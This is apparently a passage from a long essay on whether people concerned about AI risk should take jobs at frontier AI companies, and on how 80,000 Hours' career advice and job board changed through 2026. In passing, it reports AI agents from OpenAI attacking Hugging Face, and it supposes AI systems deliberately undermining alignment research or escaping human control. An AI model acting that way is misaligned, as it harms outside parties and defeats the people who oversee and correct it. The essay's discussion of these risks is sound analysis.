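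That estimate is hard to reconcile with his praise for Anthropic. He says many people think it has the best models in the world, and that many of its best staff are there because they want to work on safety. If so, their departure would take a lot of talent away from capabilities work. The effect might still be small if, as he expects, rivals took over Anthropic's investment and many of its staff, but he gave no figures. His guess matters a great deal because a large slowdown would give everyone else more time to work on safety.

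Karnofsky doesn't think everyone who cares about safety should join Anthropic, and part of his own reason for joining applies to hardly anyone else. People who work at a nonprofit can be seen as neutral, but he is married to Anthropic's president, so nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. A researcher without such ties would give up that advantage by joining.

Carlsmith is less sure that he made the right choice. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He still guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely, for example, to share evidence of danger and support regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

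He doesn't think the decision depends on that guess. He thinks a new employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, which is a good reason to avoid a harmful organisation. But some people's work may have the opposite effect, and he knows safety researchers who he thinks are right to work at companies he trusts less than Anthropic. This is close to Koehler's view that a safety role can do good at a harmful company.

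Carlsmith also considers the objection to his own job that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much. He replies that obedient systems can be dangerous too, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he wished for, and that the instructions may also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He thinks his background suits him to the work and expects to learn a lot, even if he doesn't stay.

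A commenter on the EA Forum thought Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to reach the opposite conclusion. The commenter wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight than the commenter did. That seems fairer, since a person can take a job while admitting serious doubts about it. A better criticism is that he chose not to explain his thinking on whether he could do more good elsewhere, though much of his uncertainty was about that. Readers therefore can't use his essay to judge how a company job compares with the alternatives.

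### Which company should get the safety staff

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suggests in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even a handful of worried staff could matter at a company that doesn't take the danger seriously. If he is right, perhaps people should work wherever safety staff are scarcest.

Karnofsky thinks that is right for a few people. Of every ten talented applicants who care a lot about safety, he would send eight or nine to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two to a company that needs them more. He mainly worries that reversing those numbers would make it easier for careless companies to recruit such people, so being careful would no longer help a company hire. He also has the impression that people who chose the company that needed them more have been more disappointed with how it went.

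Carlsmith is more troubled by the result of following the first half of that advice, which is that a large share of the people who worry about AI already work at Anthropic. The risks he lists include groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company in public, and too much reliance on one organisation. He decided to work there anyway because he thought this particular job suited him better than one elsewhere.

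The two positions are compatible if careful applicants also consider organisations outside the companies, as Karnofsky recommends. He suggests that people who pick employers by their number of vacancies should correct for being led mostly to companies. But his ratio is a rule of thumb, and nobody knows how many safety staff a careless company needs before another adds little. Wiblin's version seems more useful. He would first make sure every company has a few people who can raise concerns, then send the rest wherever they do their best research.

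### The argument for staying out altogether

One writer on the EA Forum advises every software engineer who asks against working at frontier AI companies, even on safety research. The writer argues that nobody at these companies has a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people, and that most of the companies' safety work helps them keep building bigger models or gives them an excuse to do so.

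Carlsmith largely agrees with the first part. He spent much of the previous year writing up the plan he considers most promising. As he summarizes it, people either get lucky and the problem needs no major scientific advance, or they get AI systems to solve it for them. Those systems might make mistakes that people can't spot, or might deliberately undermine the work. He thinks a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence on this basis.

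He joined anyway because he doesn't live in that world. He supports stopping everyone from building superintelligence until people understand it far better, but wants safety research to continue in the meantime, partly because any pause would be meant to buy time for it. He also thinks people inside companies can help bring about such limits, for example by sharing evidence of danger. The Forum writer would put more people into policy work and technical research that supports it, arguing that many politicians are privately worried and that a crisis could quickly make strict rules possible. Both kinds of work are probably necessary. The companies are taking an unacceptable risk by going ahead without a good plan, but that doesn't mean someone looking for a better one should work elsewhere.

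The writer suggests a better test is whether a company would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop making its models more powerful until it understood them, and thinks every major company fails it. 80,000 Hours put a similar question to Karnofsky, who said, speaking for himself, that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what stopping would achieve. Stopping might persuade governments and other companies that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on.

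This answer is sensible for a company considering its own influence, but it offers little reassurance, because the signs will probably be unclear. A company whose rivals are close behind can nearly always argue that stopping would achieve nothing. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. OpenAI's decision to slow work on a model in August 2026 shows that a company can act on a dangerous evaluation result, but the test requires much more than a temporary slowdown.

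The writer's second claim is that one more researcher won't improve the odds much, even if that person resists pressure to work on capabilities. Karnofsky's partial reply is that a few years ago most people in the field could only theorise or try to persuade others, whereas he can now list 39 concrete projects he would like to see happen, many with results people can check. One person can finish a project, or a useful part of one. But finishing it doesn't show that a catastrophe became less likely, and many of the projects don't require a job at a frontier company.

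Another risk is that a company keeps a useful discovery to itself. Anthropic and DeepMind do publish some of their safety research, and the writer praises them for it. Under the terms Carlsmith agreed, he needs Anthropic's approval to publish writing specifically about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that if the job stops him writing as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

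Those terms protect his opinions better than his findings. Anthropic has a good reason to release a safety method it wants rivals to adopt, but a stronger reason to keep the method secret if it also improves Anthropic's product. Outsiders can't count the papers a company holds back. Applicants can at least ask for the publication rules in writing and ask former team members whether the company ever blocked a paper.

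Some people hope to be useful by raising the alarm if something goes badly wrong. The Forum writer is sympathetic but gives three reasons for doubt. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a newcomer may never see it. Whistleblowers can usually raise the alarm only once, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive work, and this may lead them to wait too long. And evidence that alarms an expert may not convince politicians or the public. The first reason is the strongest for someone deciding whether to join, though a junior member of a testing team might see a dangerous result before most managers do.

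### What staff have managed to change

Supporters of influence from within can point to several changes. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to create similar policies over the following year. People inside the companies must have written and defended those policies. But Karnofsky says the idea grew out of conversations he had in 2023 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and the staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They developed it and urged companies to adopt it, so the policies are also an example of outside influence.

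It is also unclear how much the spread of these policies changed what companies would do under pressure. Many people took them as promises to stop if protections fell short. Karnofsky says nobody at METR intended that, and that METR's original material let a company continue if its rivals were continuing with equally poor protections, provided it was open about this. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic weakened its own requirements for protecting models from theft. He hadn't looked into these in detail and thought Anthropic's choices might have been reasonable, but he took them as a sign that voluntary policies can't be relied on when competition is intense.

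In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* encouraged people at frontier companies to use their influence while they still have it, and said there were now dozens of examples of current and former staff doing so. It named three from OpenAI:

- Employees raised concerns, in public and in private, about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments.
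- Jade Leung, who had led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.
- Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read report on how AI might develop.

Only in the first case did people change a company while they worked there. 80,000 Hours calls the commitments "meaningful" but doesn't say what they were, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI gave up. Leung and Kokotajlo had their influence after leaving OpenAI. Working there probably gave them knowledge and credibility, which supports taking these jobs to build career capital but doesn't show that they could have achieved as much by staying.

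Resignations have had mixed results too. In 2021 seven people left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, and started Anthropic. People who agree with Karnofsky will count that as a success, while those who think Anthropic sped up the race will count it as a well-intentioned disaster. The resignations of 2024 drew attention to how OpenAI had treated its Superalignment team, but OpenAI still disbanded the team.

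OpenAI's staff exerted their greatest influence in November 2023, when they forced Altman's return. This shows how much employees can achieve when the company can't function without them, but not that they will use this power to make it more careful, since they sided with Altman against directors who distrusted him.

Staff at several companies have also spoken out, with little effect that outsiders can see. Commenters under the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay noted that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. Carlsmith hadn't signed because he wanted to think more about the condition on public support. Another commenter had the impression that many people at Anthropic shared Carlsmith's fears, but that these fears did not guide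 the company's lobbying. If that is right, widespread concern among employees may not be enough to change a company's policy.

None of these cases shows what one more recruit would achieve. Most involve founders, senior researchers or large groups, while someone accepting an offer today will usually be junior and may spend years following other people's priorities. The examples are also the ones people remember, and nobody has listed the employees who raised a concern and were ignored, or who meant to raise one and never did.

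The effect of taking a safety job also depends on what the company would do if the candidate turned it down. Karnofsky says companies generally want at least some people working on safety, and move capabilities staff to safety work when their safety staff leave. If he is right, someone who takes a safety job may partly just allow another employee to stay on capabilities. But he gives no examples, and OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team doesn't fully fit the pattern.

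In an invented example, a newcomer would do a full year's worth of useful safety work each year, and an engineer moved from capabilities would do 60% as much. Hiring the newcomer instead of moving the engineer then adds 40% of a year of safety work, or about 146 days. But the engineer stays on capabilities, and by the earlier estimate based on Mowshowitz's figure of 2,000 people, 300 safety researchers would lose about 55 days between them as a result. The newcomer's net contribution is about 91 days, a quarter of what it would be if the job added a whole person to safety and nobody to capabilities. It would be negative if the engineer could do more than 85% as much safety work as the newcomer.

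80,000 Hours could collect better evidence than anyone has offered so far. Its advisers speak to many people considering these jobs, and could later ask them what happened, whether they joined or declined. For those who declined, the important facts are whether the company filled the post, whom it hired, and what the applicant did instead.

### Shares, salaries and family ties

The people best placed to describe this work are often paid by the companies, and some also own shares. A commenter called Adam asked under Carlsmith's essay why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic. His job might include judging whether Claude was safe to train further or release, and Carlsmith could lose a great deal of money by saying no.

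An Anthropic employee replied that he had argued for commercially costly decisions without ever noticing the value of his shares affecting him. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to believe him, and thought his colleagues, status and job security influenced his judgement more than the shares did. That may be true, but those influences add to the financial one and mostly push in the same direction.

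Carlsmith took the objection seriously but decided to accept the shares for now and keep reviewing the question. He wanted to be able to donate some of the money, and he also considered his own freedom, his family and perhaps having children. His frankness about his personal motives is useful because people who take these jobs rarely mention such motives when they explain the good they hope to do.

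He also pointed out a problem with expecting safety staff to refuse shares. Shares are a large part of their pay, so without them safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and researchers interested in both would have a reason to choose capabilities. Companies could avoid this by giving safety staff the same total pay in cash. The staff could still lose their salaries if they annoyed their managers, but they wouldn't lose a fortune because a model was delayed.

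Karnofsky's conflict of interest is much larger. His wife co-founded Anthropic, and in July 2025 Wiblin put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money, but didn't ask anyone to believe that, and told listeners to judge his arguments instead of trusting him.

Listeners can check some of his arguments for themselves, such as the one about why companies copy cheap measures. But the claim that matters most to his defence of the race, that few leaders of AI companies secretly wish to slow down, rests partly on what he knows of their private conversations. His confidence in Anthropic also rests partly on knowing its founders extremely well. Outsiders can't check either, so they have to decide how far to trust him on both points.

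80,000 Hours discloses part of this. The footnote in its career review covers his marriage, his link to its largest funder, and his wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. It leaves out his own job at Anthropic, although someone has updated the funder's name there since he joined. The interview page is better because its introduction includes his job, his marriage and the family's financial stake.

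Even full disclosure wouldn't show whether these ties affect the advice. Karnofsky no longer runs Coefficient Giving, and there is no evidence that he or the funder has asked 80,000 Hours to speak well of AI companies. 80,000 Hours also published a long interview in which Mowshowitz attacked its guidelines. But it could go easy on people it knows, likes and depends on without being asked. The effect could be slight, such as a difference in which guests it invites or which essays it recommends.

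80,000 Hours' reading list leans in favor of safety jobs. Neither of the two blog posts it lists about working at a frontier company opposes them, and Mowshowitz, the sharpest critic on the list, accepts them if the applicant has checked the work. 80,000 Hours could easily correct the footnote, but it would help readers more by adding a strong case against safety jobs from someone with no stake in the companies.

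## The advice and the listings in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours barely changed its review of frontier AI companies after August 2024, but it changed much of the material around it. The 2026 job board is more critical of the companies than the review is, and staff now accept far fewer reasons for listing a company's vacancy.

### The whole organisation turns to AI

Before 2025, 80,000 Hours' advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, while its podcast covered all sorts of subjects. In early 2025, the organisation announced a strategy to learn more about the risks of AI, explain how people could help, and connect more of them with jobs. It planned to expand its headhunting and draw more attention to important vacancies on its job board. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, though its old articles would stay online.

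The job board was a partial exception. Staff kept listing jobs outside AI, such as those at malaria charities, because doing so hardly gets in the way of finding AI jobs, whereas an article about malaria takes time that a writer could have spent on AI. They did set a higher bar for these listings.

A commenter, Rocky, wanted 80,000 Hours to do its AI work under a new name and keep the old organisation going, even in a reduced form. She argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace thirteen years of reputation and search rankings. She added that if transformative AI was five years away, the world also needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whatever they thought about AI. Staff replied that they had considered a second website but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was, and they admitted that they were taking a bet.

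80,000 Hours announced no new policy on company jobs that spring, but the shift made its existing policy more important. Frontier companies offer many of the jobs in AI safety, so if 80,000 Hours sends more people into the field, it will probably send more to those companies.

### What staff will not list

Later in 2025, 80,000 Hours announced its video channel, AI in Context, on the EA Forum. Geoffrey Miller, who had wanted people to stigmatise work on AGI, praised the video but asked why the job board still advertised jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said he saw dozens, including jobs in capabilities, lobbying and propaganda, and that salaries above $300,000 were tempting effective altruists to take these jobs.

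Conor Barnes asked him which jobs he meant, because 80,000 Hours had a policy of not listing capabilities jobs at frontier companies. It aimed to list only jobs that could make a real contribution to safety. He accepted that staff make mistakes and asked people to report jobs that were safety jobs in name only. In a later comment he ruled out two more kinds of job:

- jobs that staff think do net harm, even if a reader might do less harm in one than somebody else would
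- jobs that a person would have to do badly in order to do good

Barnes's policy reversed the approach Hilton defended in February 2024, when 80,000 Hours deliberately listed non-safety jobs at frontier AI companies for the career capital. That summer, 80,000 Hours limited its OpenAI listings to safety and security jobs. Barnes's policy extended the ban on capabilities jobs to every frontier company.

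Policy jobs are still hard to classify as helpful or harmful. The job board labels its company vacancies "AI safety, policy & security roles only", but someone in a policy job could help a government write good rules or lobby against them. Miller's complaint about lobbying is therefore harder to dismiss than his complaint about capabilities, though he gave no example of either.

The board says its jobs are "handpicked" to help people tackle the most pressing problems. A commenter called Jason thought readers would assume that a listed job does good by default, and that it is better for someone to do it well than for nobody to do it. An adviser might still recommend a harmful job, hoping to keep out someone worse, but Jason thought applicants would have to know that this was the plan, and he doubted a public job board could explain it. He compared this to someone who deplores prisons but recruits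 guards by describing the work as a way to advance social justice.

Barnes agreed with much of this, but he thought it "too morally fraught" to propose a harmful job to a stranger on those grounds. JackM, another commenter, had just defended the board by arguing that the companies will fill these jobs anyway, so safety-conscious people should have them. Barnes's position also meant giving up that argument.

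Barnes allowed one exception, though he couldn't think of an example. Staff might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse, if they expected someone from the job board to make it better because that person knew about effective altruism. This exception is hard to justify for a public board, because 80,000 Hours wants to reach people well beyond effective altruism and staff can't check who applies.

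Miller then made a more fundamental objection, that Barnes was assuming people could, at least in principle, keep AI far more capable than themselves reliably aligned with human values. Miller said he had never seen a serious argument that this is possible. If it isn't, he argued, all safety research at companies trying to build such systems is safetywashing and adds to the danger by making people feel secure.

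Nobody has shown that alignment is impossible either, and JackM pointed to proposals for using advanced AI to help oversee its successors. Miller's conclusion is also too broad. If alignment is impossible, some of the best evidence might come from researchers who test the strongest models and report that every method fails. Protecting models from theft would also be useful. But a researcher whose results mainly reassure the public would do harm, and under Barnes's policy staff can't exclude that job unless they already share Miller's pessimism.

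### Todd's advice on company jobs

Benjamin Todd published a rewritten version of 80,000 Hours' career guide in May 2026 as *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the book is about general methods for choosing a career, and that his own views on which problems matter most are a relatively small part of it.

He spoke about frontier companies at greater length in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His short answer on whether to work at one was still "it's complicated". He thinks the companies are among the best places in the world for research on alignment and control, and that people there can take an idea all the way into the product. But he named Redwood Research, an independent group, as proof that people can do excellent work outside them.

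The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested deciding project by project. Researchers understand so little about how models work internally that they can still learn a lot from models anyone can download. But a new model may behave badly in ways that older ones don't, so people studying its behaviour may need access before its release. Todd agreed that it depends on the project. Asking whether a project needs to be done at a company is more useful to applicants than asking whether companies have better resources, because they nearly always do.

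Todd thinks much of the disagreement about jobs at frontier AI companies comes from different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who think alignment research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only option, and working at a company doesn't help bring one about. People who think humanity will probably survive, and that nobody can stop AI development, are much keener on the jobs. He wouldn't entirely rule out joining a more careful company to help it win, which leaves some room for jobs outside safety.

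He is blunter than the review about applicants' motives. He finds it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that the most useful thing they can do is join a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He wants applicants to have a concrete strategy and to know why they can't carry it out elsewhere. He also wants them to judge a company by particular decisions, such as whether it kept a commitment when doing so put it at a disadvantage, and by what people who know its leaders well think of their character.

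It is harder for people to judge themselves. Todd suggests that they have close friends who will tell them when their standards are slipping, and that they write down in advance what they will do if certain things happen. He thinks most people shouldn't join a company whose mission they disagree with, because those who do tend to quit within a couple of years, and nearly everyone at OpenAI with strong concerns about safety has already quit. He would still like each company to have a few such people, if they can bear it.

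Todd didn't use career capital to defend company jobs in this part of the interview, though Hilton's 2023 case for them had depended on it. Todd had explained earlier why skills matter a bit less when time is short. He gave the example of someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive. He said they would make up for the lost year in four or five years, so the training would be worthwhile even with only five years to have an impact.

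The example doesn't quite work. If the person does nothing else useful during the year of training, they gain a fifth of a year's work in each year that follows, so they need five more years to break even, or six in all. To break even within five years in total, they would have to become 25% more productive. Someone who could do useful safety work today but spends three of the next five years in a capabilities job would have to become two and a half times as productive to break even in the remaining two. With ten years, they would need to become about 43% more productive. Neither figure for the capabilities job includes any harm from the job or the chance that the person never leaves it.

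Most graduates can't do useful safety work today, which makes training more worthwhile for them. But Todd thinks many people can move into AI risk work within months. Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, summarises his plan, which is to take a short course, ask organisations what they need, and produce a piece of work to show them. Qureshi also reports that METR had about 30 projects it thought valuable but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. METR is therefore a clear alternative to a frontier AI company for an engineer who wants to learn about frontier models and be useful at the same time.

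### Fewer jobs outside AI

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. The board's manager explained the decision in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*. Several models released over the previous months, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos, had improved faster than the manager expected. The manager now thought that transformative AI might well arrive within five years, that it probably wouldn't go well by default, and that progress was very unlikely to level off. The manager therefore concluded that experienced people would do much more good by working on AI.

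Staff made no change to jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism, or macrostrategy, which is research on the biggest questions about humanity's future. They kept junior jobs in the three areas they were cutting and slightly relaxed the criteria. They think some charities teach people habits that are rare elsewhere, such as putting careful probabilities on their beliefs, and they hope people who learn these habits will later work on AI.

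Since the change of strategy in 2025, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two. The manager used these figures to argue that the board wouldn't lose much of its audience through the decision, and added that such a loss wouldn't have been reason enough to keep the jobs.

That seems right about the audience, but the figures are weaker evidence of what people want, because users can click only on jobs that staff have listed, and staff had already become more selective about listing other jobs. 80,000 Hours can evidently sort users by the jobs they click on, so it could probably use similar records to answer Remmelt's 2024 question about how many people read the career review before going on to a company's website.

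The manager replied to the objection that some people would do more good outside AI by saying that personal fit usually doesn't depend on the problem, since every field needs people in operations, strategy and communications. An accountant can move from a malaria charity to an AI nonprofit, but a specialist who has studied mosquitoes for twenty years can't easily do so, and that kind of knowledge matters most in senior jobs. The manager admitted that 80,000 Hours could be wrong, and its job board now links more prominently to other boards that cover fields outside AI.

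In early 2024, 80,000 Hours listed engineering jobs at OpenAI to help people build career capital. By July 2026, it was listing junior jobs at animal charities for the same reason, and these are far less likely to speed up AI. But staff said they valued the charity jobs partly for a purpose that the employers don't share, and promised to make this clearer on the job board.

On 20 August, Yonatan Cale added to his old post that he found the board misleading again. He gave no reason, so it isn't clear whether he meant the charity jobs, the company jobs or something else. His original complaint, that users couldn't tell why a job was listed, could apply to the charity jobs if staff haven't explained them well.

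### The companies on the board

80,000 Hours shows vacancies at three frontier companies on its 2026 list of employers. Its pages on the individual companies have longer notes, written at different times.

| Company | Vacancies on the employer list | What 80,000 Hours tells applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39 | Take a safety job only with a confident case for its effect on safety (2026) |
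| OpenAI | 28 | Staff recommend hardly any jobs there, but safety and security work could be extremely important (March 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 28 | The career review discusses considerations for and against (October 2025) |

The list omits Meta and xAI, but it seems to cover only selected employers, so the board may still have jobs at those companies.

The three companies together had 95 vacancies. Among independent groups, FAR.AI had 17, Apollo Research 11 and Redwood Research 5. Someone browsing for AI safety jobs will therefore see many company vacancies even if staff don't prefer companies. Karnofsky told job-seekers to correct for this bias. Google DeepMind had only three vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job-board page *Google DeepMind* in October 2025. Either the company was hiring many more safety staff by 2026 or 80,000 Hours had become willing to list more of its jobs.

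On 80,000 Hours' job-board page *Anthropic*, staff say that the frontier companies are racing towards self-improving AI, which people could rapidly lose control of. They call this "gambling with our future". They want applicants to compare the job with their other options and to check their reasoning with someone else, such as an 80,000 Hours adviser.

This is a much stronger warning than the 2024 notes, in which staff told applicants about "concerns". It also puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to join, which comes close to the "err on the side of not joining" that a commenter had wanted in the review. In the review, 80,000 Hours remains more encouraging about the same jobs and says that some safety roles are probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere for people who suit them. The two can be consistent, since a few jobs may be excellent even if most applicants should hesitate,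 but someone who reads only one could misunderstand what 80,000 Hours thinks.

The note also partly addresses Habryka's complaint that 80,000 Hours couldn't publish a bad rating. Staff now use the same page to list an employer's jobs and condemn what the employer is doing. The danger they describe comes from all the frontier companies, so the warning belongs on OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's pages as much as on Anthropic's.

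In March 2026, the OpenAI note was confusing in a different way. On 80,000 Hours' job-board page *OpenAI*, above a list of 30 roles, staff wrote that they "do not recommend almost any roles" at the company. They presumably meant that the 30 were a small part of OpenAI's hiring, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether they recommended those 30. They also invited anyone with an offer from OpenAI to contact them for advice, which is probably more useful than a longer note.

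The employer list includes none of these warnings. On it, 80,000 Hours describes all three companies in the same words, as a "frontier AI research and product company" with teams working on alignment, policy and security. People have to open a company's page to learn that staff think it is gambling with their future.

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have changed its listing policy after the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its public response concerned government policy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*, Robert Wiblin thinks slowing the AI race meaningfully will probably take another shock at least as large. He wants people to work out proposals beforehand. One is to make companies wait six months after they finish training a model before using it internally, so that they couldn't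 use their newest models to build the next ones.

### A comparison from summer 2024

In September 2026, the review's comparison of the companies still began "As of summer 2024". 80,000 Hours also still wrote that the companies might build AGI "potentially in the next few decades", while the manager of its job board was planning for transformative AI within five years.

Anthropic comes out of the review best, partly because of its 2023 responsible scaling policy, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

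One argument for the change is Karnofsky's point that a company may achieve nothing by stopping while its rivals carry on. But the change matters a great deal to applicants who would take a non-safety job only at a company they could trust to stop. It also fits Koehler's prediction that commercial pressure would make the companies behave more alike.

The review's account of OpenAI ends with the legal struggle over nonprofit control, which 80,000 Hours describes as continuing into 2025. It doesn't mention the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents probably carried out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A month later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved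 a model due for release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

An applicant could draw opposite lessons from these events. OpenAI had failed to control its agents, which is a serious mark against the company. But delaying a product is expensive, and the review tells applicants to look for costly decisions like this. The pauses are better evidence of caution than any statement in a job advert, though OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company. They don't disprove Todd's view that companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily, because he was talking about a much longer pause before AI begins to accelerate its own development.

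80,000 Hours bases its low opinion of Meta partly on Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI safety who was the company's chief AI scientist and has since left. Some senior staff at Meta say they want more caution. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people from Meta, had signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several companies also signed. Signing a statement is much easier than delaying a launch, so applicants still have to find out what the signatories' companies do.

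Google DeepMind gets the least attention. According to the review, it has "to some extent" expressed concern about catastrophic risks, has a safety policy, employs alignment researchers, and came third in AI Lab Watch's 2024 scores. The job board lists 28 of its vacancies, so applicants need more information than this.

The review warns that it may become outdated quickly. Its advice to judge the role first has lasted better than its comparison of companies, and a security engineer can still use that advice. But an engineer deciding whether to feel "awesome" about a company needs to know what the company did this year, and 80,000 Hours has staff who follow the companies closely enough to tell them.

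### Advice for people already inside

80,000 Hours wrote *What should you do next?*, the page that encourages company staff to use their influence, for people who had watched its video about Sam Altman and OpenAI. There, 80,000 Hours asks visitors whether they work at a frontier company or expect to soon, have political or public influence, or have professional skills that could affect how people build and use AI. Its examples of company jobs include research, engineering, policy and operations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

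It tells the company staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Many of them hold jobs that 80,000 Hours advises readers not to take and would not list. The two positions are compatible because an engineer who already trains models has knowledge and contacts that a newcomer lacks, and can raise a concern now whether or not it was right to take the job.

80,000 Hours doesn't explain on the page why the influence may disappear, but Todd's forecasts suggest a reason. OpenAI's employees forced Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave. If AI takes over much of the research, as Todd thinks it might within a few years, such a threat will be less effective. That is a good reason for current staff to act early, but it makes the same plan less attractive to a graduate, who might spend those years becoming senior enough to have influence. 80,000 Hours addresses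 people who "expect to" join soon as well as current staff, so it risks encouraging newcomers to join for the sake of influence, even though its review says this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take the job.
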